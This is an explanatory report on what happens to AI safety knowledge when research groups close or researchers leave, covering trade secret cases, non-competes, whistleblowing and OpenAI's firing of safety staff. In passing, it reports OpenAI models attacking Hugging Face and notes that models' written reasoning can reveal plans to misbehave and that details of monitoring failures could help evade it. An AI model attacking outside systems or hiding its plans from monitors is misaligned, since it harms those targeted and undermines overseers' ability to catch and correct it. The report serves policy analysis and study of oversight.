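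FHI's AI research and policy work survived the closure well because other employers and funders wanted it. FHI also worked on less marketable questions, such as why we see no sign of alien civilisations and how to reason about our place in history. Individual researchers can still write about these questions, but they no longer have an institute that pays a group to discuss them over many years.

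### MIRI's unpublished research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is still open, but it has abandoned much of its earlier research. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded its predecessor in 2000. During the 2010s, MIRI published mathematical work on how to make advanced AI safe, including a 2015 paper on corrigibility, which means that people can correct a system or switch it off without the system resisting.

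In 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most new results private unless it specifically decided to release them. It worried that a better understanding of how AI works could help people build more powerful systems before anyone knew how to make them safe. The policy also let researchers explore an idea without first deciding whether it was safe to publish.

Two years later, MIRI said that the main research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed, and that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to prioritise it. Outsiders did not see most of the evidence for this conclusion. In January 2024, MIRI announced that it had shifted its priorities to policy and public communication, and called for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Later that year, the researchers working on its older mathematical programme left to continue the work independently.

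Keeping results private may have been reasonable if MIRI was right about the danger, but it also kept failed experiments from other researchers, who could have avoided repeating them or noticed mistakes in them. MIRI's donors also had to judge a large part of its work without seeing it. In April 2020 MIRI announced a $7.7 million grant from Open Philanthropy, eight months before it reported that the programme had failed.

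### What becomes of unpublished safety results

Unpublished results normally stay with the organisation. MIRI's leaders, who chose to keep theirs private, can still decide to release them. A company can also release its results later, but it often has commercial reasons for secrecy, and after a reorganisation nobody may remember that a file exists. When a university institute closes, as FHI did, the university remains but may have no one who can tell an important draft from an abandoned one.

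Researchers remember the general lessons and may reach the same result again elsewhere, but they are less likely to remember the exact data, settings and failed attempts that others would need to check it. Findings can also lose value over time. A test of how GPT-4 responded to a particular kind of training is less useful now that OpenAI has retired the model, but an explanation of why a whole approach fails could still save someone months of work.

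Publishing also becomes less dangerous as other groups discover the same ideas. A sensible policy would therefore give each private result a review date and name a person who can release it if the organisation loses interest. Even a list of project titles that notes whether each project worked would help researchers avoid dead ends without revealing much. It would also show how much is missing, since outsiders currently can't tell whether the closures left a few weak drafts or several years of useful research unpublished.

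### Whether dispersal spreads safety or weakens it

Optimists argue that safety research works better when it isn't confined to one team. They say product engineers make hundreds of decisions that a separate group would see too late, and staff who leave take their ideas to new organisations. Brockman argued for this in August 2026, promising "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. Research on weak-to-strong generalisation continued after its team had gone, which supports part of his case, as does the history of FHI.

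Besides doing research, a company's safety staff need to compare risks across teams, remember what the company has promised, and object to a launch when most colleagues want it to go ahead. A former employee told Obsolete that, even from inside OpenAI, it was hard to find out which safety promises the company had made, whether it had kept them and who was responsible for each. OpenAI still had a Preparedness team for part of the period when people complained about this, so having a dedicated team isn't enough to solve the problem. Whether the team's leader has any power seems to matter more. Another former employee said that Aleksander Mądry, the first head of Preparedness, had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any power. OpenAI moved him to other work in July 2024.

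Staff counts are only limited evidence of how much safety expertise a lab has lost. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that departures had cut the number of people doing such work there from about 30 to about 16. This suggests that OpenAI lost expertise rather than just moving it between teams. But the figure is one former employee's estimate, and it excludes product engineers who spend part of their time on safety. Some prominent AI researchers, including Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, thought concern about AGI was overhyped. If they were right, losing these specialists would matter less.

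Some of OpenAI's safety reporting got worse in early 2025, while the company was spreading preparedness work across teams. It released its Deep Research tool weeks before the tool's safety report, and released GPT-4.1 without one, saying it was not a frontier model. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. The company disputed that its practices had become less rigorous. These problems fit the pessimistic view, but competition with other developers could also explain them, because a rushed company may cut testing however its safety teams are organised.

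OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face before the company supposedly closed its Preparedness team, so the closure can't have caused the attack. If anything, the attack shows that having a dedicated team wasn't enough to prevent it. Axios cites a Wired report that the teams aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were going through a messy reorganisation at the time. The reorganisation could have distracted them, but nobody has shown that it did.

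OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra about three months after the merger, which is good evidence that someone there could still block a release, though the evidence would be stronger if the public knew who. If safety staff found the problems and persuaded reluctant executives, the new structure worked as Chen said it would. If executives acted mainly because earlier incidents had embarrassed the company, the decision is much weaker evidence of what happens when a model's faults are not already in the news. In October 2026 OpenAI also fired several safety researchers over an alleged "breach of trust", and CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports the researchers' claim that the firings would make others afraid to raise concerns.

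A record of disagreements would best distinguish the two views. For each major model, it would show when safety staff first raised a problem, what they recommended, who made the decision and whether the problem appeared after release. If integration works, the record should show staff raising problems earlier and launches changing more often in response. If dispersal has left nobody in charge, it should show more warnings stalling between teams and more promises lapsing without anyone deciding to drop them. Researchers would need records from before and after a reorganisation, preferably from several companies, because models and competition also change during a reorganisation.

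No AI company has published a record like that. OpenAI probably has much of the raw material, since its Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and its leaders accept or reject them. The board's safety committee could ask for a count of the rejections without revealing secrets about the models.

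## What departing researchers know and what they may use

When Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, he could go on studying weak-to-strong generalisation because the method was already public. Most departures are less clear. An engineer who has spent three years training large models may be able to tell from a graph that a run is about to become unstable. This is a general skill that the engineer can use for any employer. The same engineer may remember the exact training data mix that fixed a problem in an unreleased model. If the mix is still confidential, trade secret law can stop the engineer from giving it to a rival, even from memory. Copying the file that records the mix can be a crime even if no one ever uses it.

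### When knowledge counts as a trade secret

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets companies sue in federal court over the misappropriation of trade secrets. Information qualifies as a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. It must also be valuable because people who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't easily find it out by proper means. Proper means include independent discovery and taking apart a lawfully bought product. A rival that works out a training method for itself can therefore use it freely, and once enough rivals have done so, the method no longer qualifies as a trade secret.

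The owner must also show misappropriation. The *Notice of Questions for Hearing*, issued by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in a case between xAI and OpenAI, lists three forms: acquiring a secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone obtained it improperly; disclosing it without the owner's consent; and using it without consent. The law exempts people who report suspected crimes to the government in confidence.

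Judges separate a secret from ordinary skill by looking at how specific the knowledge is, whether others in the field already have it and whether the employee brought it from an earlier job. Memorised information can count as a secret, and some US courts have protected customer lists that salespeople carried only in their heads. Knowledge of failure can count too, if it took expensive research to learn that a process doesn't work. This is awkward in AI, where much of an experienced researcher's value comes from knowing what not to try. Someone who has watched a method fail at one company can't honestly recommend it at the next, but steering new colleagues away from it might count as using the first company's secret.

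Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a judge can't stop people from taking a job merely because of what they know. Any conditions on the job need evidence that the person threatens to misuse a secret. Some state courts have blocked moves when they thought the employee would inevitably disclose secrets in the new job, but California's courts reject that reasoning. A former employer's best evidence in California is often that the employee copied files.

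### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the data centres where it trains AI models. He copied text from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents, an estimated 14,000 pages, copied between spring 2022 and spring 2023.

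The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes how Ding copied more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets. They covered Google's custom AI chips, its network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. While copying them, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and by early 2023 he was founding his own company, Zhisuan. He told investors he could adapt Google's designs to make a supercomputer for AI. He saved the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned within two weeks.

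Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets and that prosecutors had turned Google's staff rules into criminal law. "You can be a bad employee," one of them told the jury (Bloomberg Law, *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*, 2026). In closing, the defence stressed that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files (Bloomberg Law, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, 2026). But the federal theft law covers copying a trade secret while intending to benefit someone other than its owner, so prosecutors didn't have to prove that Ding had built anything with it.

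In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on all fourteen counts, seven of theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts on 20 August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He did so because, in the case prosecutors had put to the jury, Ding finished stealing the files in April 2023, while the evidence that he hoped to work with Chinese state bodies came from that autumn. The theft counts stood. In June, Chhabria had found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

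Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives his fine as $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives it as $25,000. In an earlier case, the self-driving car engineer Anthony Levandowski got 18 months for stealing trade secrets from Google (Rosenblatt, 2020, *Ex-Uber exec gets 18-month prison term for trade theft from Google*).

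Ding is appealing. In October the US government also sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, according to Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026). Sanctions can hinder a company's business, and a court can make a person give up files. But Ding still knows what he learned in more than four years at Google, and he can lawfully use whatever part of it is general skill.

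### Xuechen Li, xAI and OpenAI

Xuechen Li was among the first 20 or so engineers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and had access to every part of the technology behind its chatbot, Grok. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that he copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage on 25 July 2025. He had received the last of about $7 million from selling xAI shares that day. He resigned three days later, after accepting a job at OpenAI. According to xAI, Li renamed and compressed the files, deleted logs to hide what he had done, and later admitted the theft in a handwritten document with his lawyer present.

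Li's contract required him to return all confidential material, delete any copies on his own devices and let xAI check that he had. When he left, he signed a certificate saying he had done so. These terms mainly give a company grounds to sue, since someone who intends to keep files will sign the certificate anyway. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* reports that xAI also alleges Li changed the password of an important account a week before he authorised the company to search it.

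The contract also defined confidential information to include "know-how" and any non-public information that a competitor could use against xAI. An employer can't make general skill its property just by defining it as confidential. In 2020 a California appeals court refused to enforce confidentiality terms so broad that they effectively kept a securities trader out of his profession.

On 2 September 2025 a judge issued a temporary order against Li (US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025)). He had three business days to hand over his devices and online accounts for a search lasting up to 14 days, and to list everywhere he had stored xAI's information. He could not delete anything himself, because that might destroy evidence. Until xAI confirmed that it had removed its information, he could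 not work on generative AI for OpenAI or any other competitor, or discuss the subject with their staff. The order would expire on 7 October unless the court extended it. Li, who also faced a criminal investigation, could object to parts of the order on the ground that they would force him to incriminate himself.

For those weeks, Li was in much the same position as someone with a non-compete clause, which California doesn't allow employers to impose. But the ban depended on evidence about files and would end once they were gone. It also depended on xAI having staff who could search the devices and confirm the deletion, and a company that had closed would have had no such staff.

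xAI had much less success against Li's prospective employer. It sued OpenAI in September 2025, pointing to eight employees who had moved there at around the same time. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 and again in June, the second time without permission to try again. She ruled that asking a recruit about past projects is a routine part of hiring and does not amount to encouraging theft, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports. Sarah Tishler, a lawyer quoted in Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit*, explained that xAI had to show that OpenAI had received and used its secrets. Hiring people who might have taken them was not enough.

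Use of a trade secret is particularly hard to prove in AI. Stolen source code may turn up word for word in a rival's product, but a better training recipe only makes the model somewhat better, and that improvement has many possible explanations. The former employer would probably need the rival's training records, and a court may not order their release without some evidence of misuse. Companies keep suing anyway. By July 2026, OpenAI was seeking $1 million in legal fees from xAI, days after Apple had sued OpenAI over trade secrets (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*).

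In October 2026 the authorities arrested a serving OpenAI engineer. Prosecutors allege that he hid an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*. OpenAI's staff found the recorder on 30 September, and its contents were encrypted. The engineer's defence has asked the public to withhold judgment, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026). He is charged with intercepting private conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. The case is simpler to bring than Ding's because prosecutors don't have to show that anyone in the room discussed a trade secret. But the charge applies only to covert recording, so an employee who was invited to the same meeting and remembered what people said would not have committed this offence.

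### Non-competes, paid notice and export rules

Some employers try to delay a departing researcher's next job because it is hard to prove what someone has done with remembered information. A non-compete clause bars a former employee from working for competitors in any role for a set period. California has refused to enforce such clauses against employees since the nineteenth century. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that this helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology firms around Boston, because engineers who changed jobs spread know-how through the industry. Job changes also spread knowledge of how to build dangerous systems and how to make them safer.

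English courts enforce a non-compete if it goes no further than necessary to protect a legitimate business interest. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that London-based Google DeepMind had imposed six-month non-competes on some staff working on its Gemini models and non-competes of up to a year on some senior researchers. Staff could receive pay during these periods. Google said it used non-competes selectively and that its contracts were in line with the market. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that people from DeepMind contacted him every week asking how to escape their notice periods and non-competes.

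An employer can also put someone who has resigned on garden leave. The employee stays on the payroll through the notice period, away from colleagues and documents, and can't start another job. Courts accept this more readily because the person is still employed and paid.

Delay works because AI knowledge ages quickly. The RAND figure is that better methods halved the computing needed for a given result about every eight months. At that rate, a secret that halves a company's training costs gives it roughly eight months' head start, so a researcher who waits a year may arrive with confidential details that the new employer no longer needs. The rate is an average, though, and some ideas stay secret for longer. Delay doesn't reduce a researcher's general skill, and it holds back safety researchers as much as those who build more powerful models.

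Waiting periods can also end early if the employer collapses. English courts have held since 1909 that an employer that wrongfully dismisses someone, for example by refusing to pay for the notice period, generally loses the right to enforce a non-compete. A London AI company that ran out of money and dismissed its researchers without notice or notice pay might therefore free them all to join competitors immediately.

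The state enforces export rules, so they don't have this weakness. Under the US Export Administration Regulations, explaining controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, even in conversation, can count as exporting it to that person's country. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and the company or individual responsible may need a government licence first. The rule doesn't apply to permanent residents of the United States or people with asylum there, and it doesn't cover published information or most university research that the researchers intend to publish. Since 2022, US citizens and permanent residents have also needed a licence for some work that supports advanced chip production in China, even if they use only their own skill.

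In AI, these rules apply most clearly to chip design and manufacturing. Much of what a model developer's staff know falls outside them, either because someone has published it or because the government has not put it on the control list. (Controls on the weights themselves are a separate matter.)

| Restraint | What it prevents | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secret law | Acquiring, disclosing or using a particular secret improperly | Until the information is no longer secret |
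| Confidentiality agreement | Disclosing or using whatever it validly covers | Often no end date |
| Non-compete clause | Working for a competitor | Reportedly six months to a year at Google DeepMind; void in California |
| Garden leave | Starting a new job | The notice period |
| Export rules | Sharing controlled technology with certain people, or doing certain work, without a licence | As long as the government keeps the control |

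### Whether knowledge dies when the work stops

All these restraints assume that a departing researcher takes something valuable. The old employer may also lose it if the remaining staff can't do what the researcher did. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the strongest version of this argument, about nuclear weapons, in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They interviewed dozens of American weapons designers, who said their work depended on judgement that new colleagues took years to acquire by working alongside experienced ones. Computer models of an explosion were too crude to use without that judgement.

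MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons would be partly uninvented if design work stopped and that generation of designers retired. A later government would have the documents and know that a bomb was possible, but it would have to rediscover much of the skill. They pointed out that the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, but the Soviets still took four years to test a copy. Britain did not test a bomb until 1952, although some of its scientists had worked on the American one.

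Those delays are limited evidence because both countries also had to build reactors and produce plutonium. A later American case isolates the problem better. In the 2000s the United States tried to resume making Fogbank, a classified material used in some of its warheads. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported in 2009 that the responsible agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had left. According to an account from Los Alamos National Laboratory, engineers eventually found that the old process had left an essential impurity in one ingredient, and that modern cleaning removed it. The original workers had not known the impurity was needed, so even perfect records of what they knew would not have included this.

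Something similar could happen in AI. A team may get good results from a data filter without knowing which of its quirks matters, and its successors may tidy the code and make the model worse. If somebody kept the old code, the data and the software it ran on, the successors can usually find out why within days by running the old and new code side by side, which was not possible with a chemical process that had stopped twenty years earlier.

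AI researchers also publish a lot of what weapons designers kept to themselves. In 2022 Meta released the logbook its engineers wrote while training OPT-175B, a large language model. It recorded hardware failures, restarts and attempts to rescue the run when training became unstable, which is close to what an apprentice would learn by sitting next to the engineers. Open-weight developers have since published long technical reports, though they often leave out details of their data. Many companies now train large models, so the practice continues when any one of them stops.

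If only five people have ever run a certain kind of test on a frontier model, and the company moves them all to other work, the practice can stop everywhere at once. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument probably fits a small safety team like this better than it fits AI development as a whole.

### Models that can replace a departed researcher

The newest objection to the argument is that AI systems now do some of the research. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work. The estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models, so the exact share is uncertain, but an increase that large in six months is hard to explain by rating errors alone.

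If a model can plan experiments, write the code and interpret the results, a company loses less when a researcher resigns. The model can also read far more of what the researcher left behind, including old logs that no new employee would have time to read. Skill stored in a model can be copied, unlike a person's. Anyone who can pay for a capable public model gets some research ability with it, even a small group that could never have hired an experienced engineer, so restrictions on departing staff do less to slow rivals.

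The 26% figure doesn't show that Claude has replaced a quarter of the staff's tacit knowledge, because people probably hand over tasks with clear goals and easily checked results first. Claude's gains on weak-to-strong generalisation, for example, came on small models, and one of its methods didn't clearly help a much larger one. Experienced researchers are valuable partly because they can guess which results on small models will hold for larger ones. That one result isn't enough to show that Claude can't learn to make such guesses.

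Relying on models could also bring back MacKenzie and Spinardi's problem. People who no longer run experiments get less practice at noticing when one has gone wrong, and a company needs that skill to supervise its AI researchers. If the developer then retired the model or cut off access, a customer that had let its own experts go would lose both the human skill and the model that replaced it. No one has measured whether this is happening in AI laboratories.

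### What happened to Soviet weapons scientists

Governments have faced the departure of experts with dangerous knowledge before. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, thousands of people who knew how to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons had an employer that could barely pay them. Western governments worried that Iran, North Korea or others would hire them.

In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. From 1994 it paid former weapons scientists directly and tax-free to do civilian research. Over the next two decades it supported tens of thousands of people. Many worked on their grants part-time and kept their old jobs, so the centre could not be sure what they did the rest of the time. Russia later withdrew, and the centre moved to Kazakhstan.

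In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber tested whether such grants made a difference by surveying 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists. About 20% said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Scientists who had received Western grants were significantly less likely to say so, while Russian grants made no such difference. This suggests that contact with Western colleagues, or the hope of more Western work, mattered as well as the money.

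The survey asked whether respondents would consider a job, which is much weaker evidence than taking one, and some may have hidden an interest that they knew would look bad. Those who won Western grants may already have been more interested in working with the West. The sample was also much broader than the small group who could design a weapon. Those few matter most, and one recruit can make a great difference even if nearly everyone else stays at home. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that a foreign expert had worked in Iran from about 1996 to 2002. A member state had told the agency that he had spent much of his career in his own country's nuclear weapons programme, and the agency had strong indications that his work helped Iran develop a system for detonating high explosives.

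The comparison with AI researchers holds best for a small group with rare and dangerous skills whose employer suddenly fails. A specialist who has spent years learning how a model can help with biological weapons would be valuable to someone seeking such weapons, and an offer of decent work elsewhere would be a cheap precaution. Ball and Gerber's results also suggest that it matters who makes the offer. A grant that keeps a researcher in touch with careful colleagues may do more good than the same amount of severance pay.

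The comparison with Russian weapons scientists fails on money. A modest grant could change the life of a Russian physicist whose salary was months late, but it would mean little to someone in Li's position, with $7 million from selling shares and a job waiting at a rival. Most AI researchers have plenty of lawful offers, often from the companies building the most powerful models. Moves are also harder to detect in AI. A bomb designer who moved to Iran left the accepted market for that skill, and border officials could look for such a move. An AI researcher who switches from safety tests to making models more capable may not even change employers.

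Safety researchers whose teams have closed are closer to the Soviet case in that they too may have to give up their speciality to stay employed, because few organisations pay for it. A grant would have to compete with an AI company's salary, but only for researchers who already wanted to continue the work.

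## What departing researchers may say in public

AI companies use contracts to limit what researchers say after they leave, because a former researcher who talks to a journalist, a regulator or an outside safety group can embarrass the company. That researcher may also be the only person able to tell outsiders about a danger. In the United States, the constitutional right to free speech restricts the government, so it seldom helps someone who has promised a private employer to keep quiet.

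### Confidentiality, non-disparagement and shares

The confidentiality agreement that staff usually sign when they join restricts them from sharing the company's confidential information. It doesn't stop them from giving an opinion or discussing what the company has published. A former employee who thinks the company tests its models too hastily can say so, but she may have to leave out the unpublished test schedule that would convince a sceptic.

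A non-disparagement clause can forbid a departing researcher from criticizing the company, even if the criticism is true and rests entirely on public documents. Companies usually ask for this clause when someone leaves, in return for severance pay. Some agreements also forbid the person from mentioning that the agreement exists, so outsiders can't tell whether a former employee who stays quiet is satisfied or has signed one.

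Departing researchers who refuse to promise not to criticise the company can lose a lot of money in shares. AI start-ups pay their staff partly in shares, which vest (become the employee's own) over several years. If a contract lets the company cancel vested shares, the company can punish a critic without suing. When a private company arranges for staff to sell their shares, it can also decide who may take part, and anyone left out may be unable to turn their shares into cash.

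### Daniel Kokotajlo and the "Right to Warn"

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing.

That May, the news site Vox published OpenAI's exit documents, which allowed the company to cancel the vested equity of people who didn't sign. Chief executive Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never done so and that he was embarrassed by the provision. The company removed non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from theirs. Kokotajlo kept his equity. Sayidali and colleagues point out that he did so because of press coverage, since the law offered him little protection.

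In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, and many of the risks the signatories feared did not involve breaking the law.

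The signatories asked companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to block criticism about risk, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. If those channels failed, they wanted companies not to punish people for publicly disclosing confidential information about risks. They accepted that companies could still protect trade secrets.

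The following month, OpenAI whistleblowers told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's severance and confidentiality agreements were illegally restrictive. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024) reports that Senator Chuck Grassley then took up the matter with OpenAI. In a letter, Senator Schatz's office noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to have strict non-retaliation policies, and asked whether the company followed the same practice. Anthropic had also put non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements, and in July 2024 it told signatories that they were free to raise safety concerns.

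### Jacob Coxon's warning

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He had worked as a researcher for three years, first at OpenAI and then, for the last four months, at Anthropic. On 8 September he wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that could improve itself, and that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

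*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that Coxon gave up his equity. He may not have faced the kind of threat that Kokotajlo did. Start-ups commonly vest no shares during an employee's first year, so Coxon may have lost his simply by leaving early. Two researchers who still worked at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with him.

His posts gave a general judgement about the industry and revealed no technical secrets, so a confidentiality agreement would not normally prevent them. The lack of detail also made his warning hard to check. One senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who made such extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility. A warning with evidence about a particular model would be harder to dismiss, but publishing it would be much more likely to break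 a contract.

Dozens of members of Congress called for action. Representative Ted Lieu promoted his bill requiring a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems, and Senator Bernie Sanders announced legislation to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee on AI. According to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), the posts also led three senators from opposite sides of the AI debate to back one bill.

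The leaders of Congress showed much less urgency. The House had four working days left before the November election, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote only on a narrow bill about data centres. Many Democrats talked about acting in 2027. Their party takes the majority in January, and Dille (2026) reports in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that an industry coalition is already lobbying them. Coxon's warning quickly got Congress talking about AI, but it had not led to a law.

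New York City was quicker to hold a hearing. Coxon testified before the City Council on 5 October and repeated his warning. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had agreed to send representatives after Council speaker Julie Menin raised the possibility of subpoenas, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). One of Menin's bills would give whistleblowers part of any fine that resulted from their report. That money could make up for lost shares, but only if the company had broken a rule that carried a fine.

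### The three OpenAI firings

OpenAI fired three safety employees around 1 October 2026. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of its models' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to examine the attack independently, and Korbak was also METR's technical contact. Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

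A week later they published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny acting outside the mandates of their jobs. OpenAI answered that an investigation had found a breach of trust. It told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but didn't disclose the specific violations. The table compares the two accounts.

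| Point | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the firings | Balesni believes that they put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests | They broke clear policies on sensitive information; speaking out about safety was not the reason |
| Contact with METR | Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him over how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job | It did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face attack |
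| An executive's email | Wang had access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it; she opened a sensitive email by accident and reported this within minutes | No details given |
| Work with other companies | Balesni kept his managers informed, discussed the work with board members and executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents | No details given |
| A leak to the news site The Information | None of them was the source, and the article damaged their own work | No details given |

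The leaked story concerned whether people could still monitor OpenAI's Astra model. Developers can read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, and that reasoning sometimes reveals a plan to misbehave. All three researchers had worked to preserve this kind of monitoring. Balesni was trying to get several companies to commit to preserving it, which he could hardly do without talking to people outside OpenAI.

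The METR dispute is difficult to judge because both accounts could be partly true. Korbak's job required him to talk to METR, but OpenAI may not have approved everything he said. According to the letter, though, the company was still writing its policies on the investigation at the time, so it may have punished him under a rule that was unclear when he acted. An outsider would need the messages, the dated policies and a record of who had approved what to judge the dispute.

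Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, describes reports that OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), OpenAI suspected a leak of model designs. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. If any messages were deleted, that doesn't show that they did, but it makes it harder for them to prove that the chats were harmless.

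Twenty House Democrats led by Representative Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI on 29 October to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them. They requested answers by 13 November and a promise not to fire people who share safety information. Their letter also said that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. According to the letter, the executives replied that testing had to move fast to keep releases on schedule. If this is accurate, employees had raised the relevant problem through the proper channel and OpenAI did not act on it.

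A follow-up letter from the Office of Representative Casar adds that OpenAI had earlier referred Congress to assessments of the attack by METR and Redwood. The company was evidently willing to rely on outside evaluators when it had approved their work. Private chats with someone at one of those organisations are different, but staff needed to know what OpenAI allowed. The researchers asked the company to state its rules clearly and to keep Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.

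In a similar dispute in 2024, OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, though Woo and Palazzolo could not establish what they had leaked. The essay *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* relays Aschenbrenner's account that he had shared a brainstorming memo with outside researchers after removing what he considered confidential. He said OpenAI objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028, which he regarded as already public.

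The 2026 letter also contains some evidence in OpenAI's favour. The three who wrote it describe a company that had encouraged them to disagree openly, and mention that 394 employees had signed a petition on pacing frontier AI development. A company trying to silence all criticism would probably not have tolerated that. Their argument about the effect of the firings is more convincing, because colleagues who don't know what the offence was can't be sure of avoiding it.

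### The case for secrecy

AI companies have strong reasons to control what staff tell outsiders. Employees can reveal know-how in a friendly conversation, and foreign governments and rivals have a clear incentive to befriend talkative ones. OpenAI's managers had good grounds to worry about leaks, because staff had found the hidden recorder only the day before the firings became public.

Safety information can also be dangerous. An employee who explains why a company's monitoring fails also tells attackers how to avoid it, and a test that shows how well a model can hack may include a working attack. Even sending these details to a well-meaning evaluator puts another copy on computers that may be less secure than the company's.

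A company can't easily let each researcher decide what is sensitive. Aschenbrenner and Balesni both took care to remove confidential details before sharing documents, but one person may not know which harmless-looking facts a rival could combine to infer something confidential. If executives stop trusting their safety staff, they will probably share less with them. Fewer people will then be able to spot problems, which is a serious drawback even for those who care only about safety.

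OpenAI may also have good reasons for giving few details about the firings. A fuller explanation could reveal the information it was trying to protect, expose the three to worse publicity, or weaken the company's position if they sue. The lack of detail is therefore only weak evidence that OpenAI has nothing to reveal.

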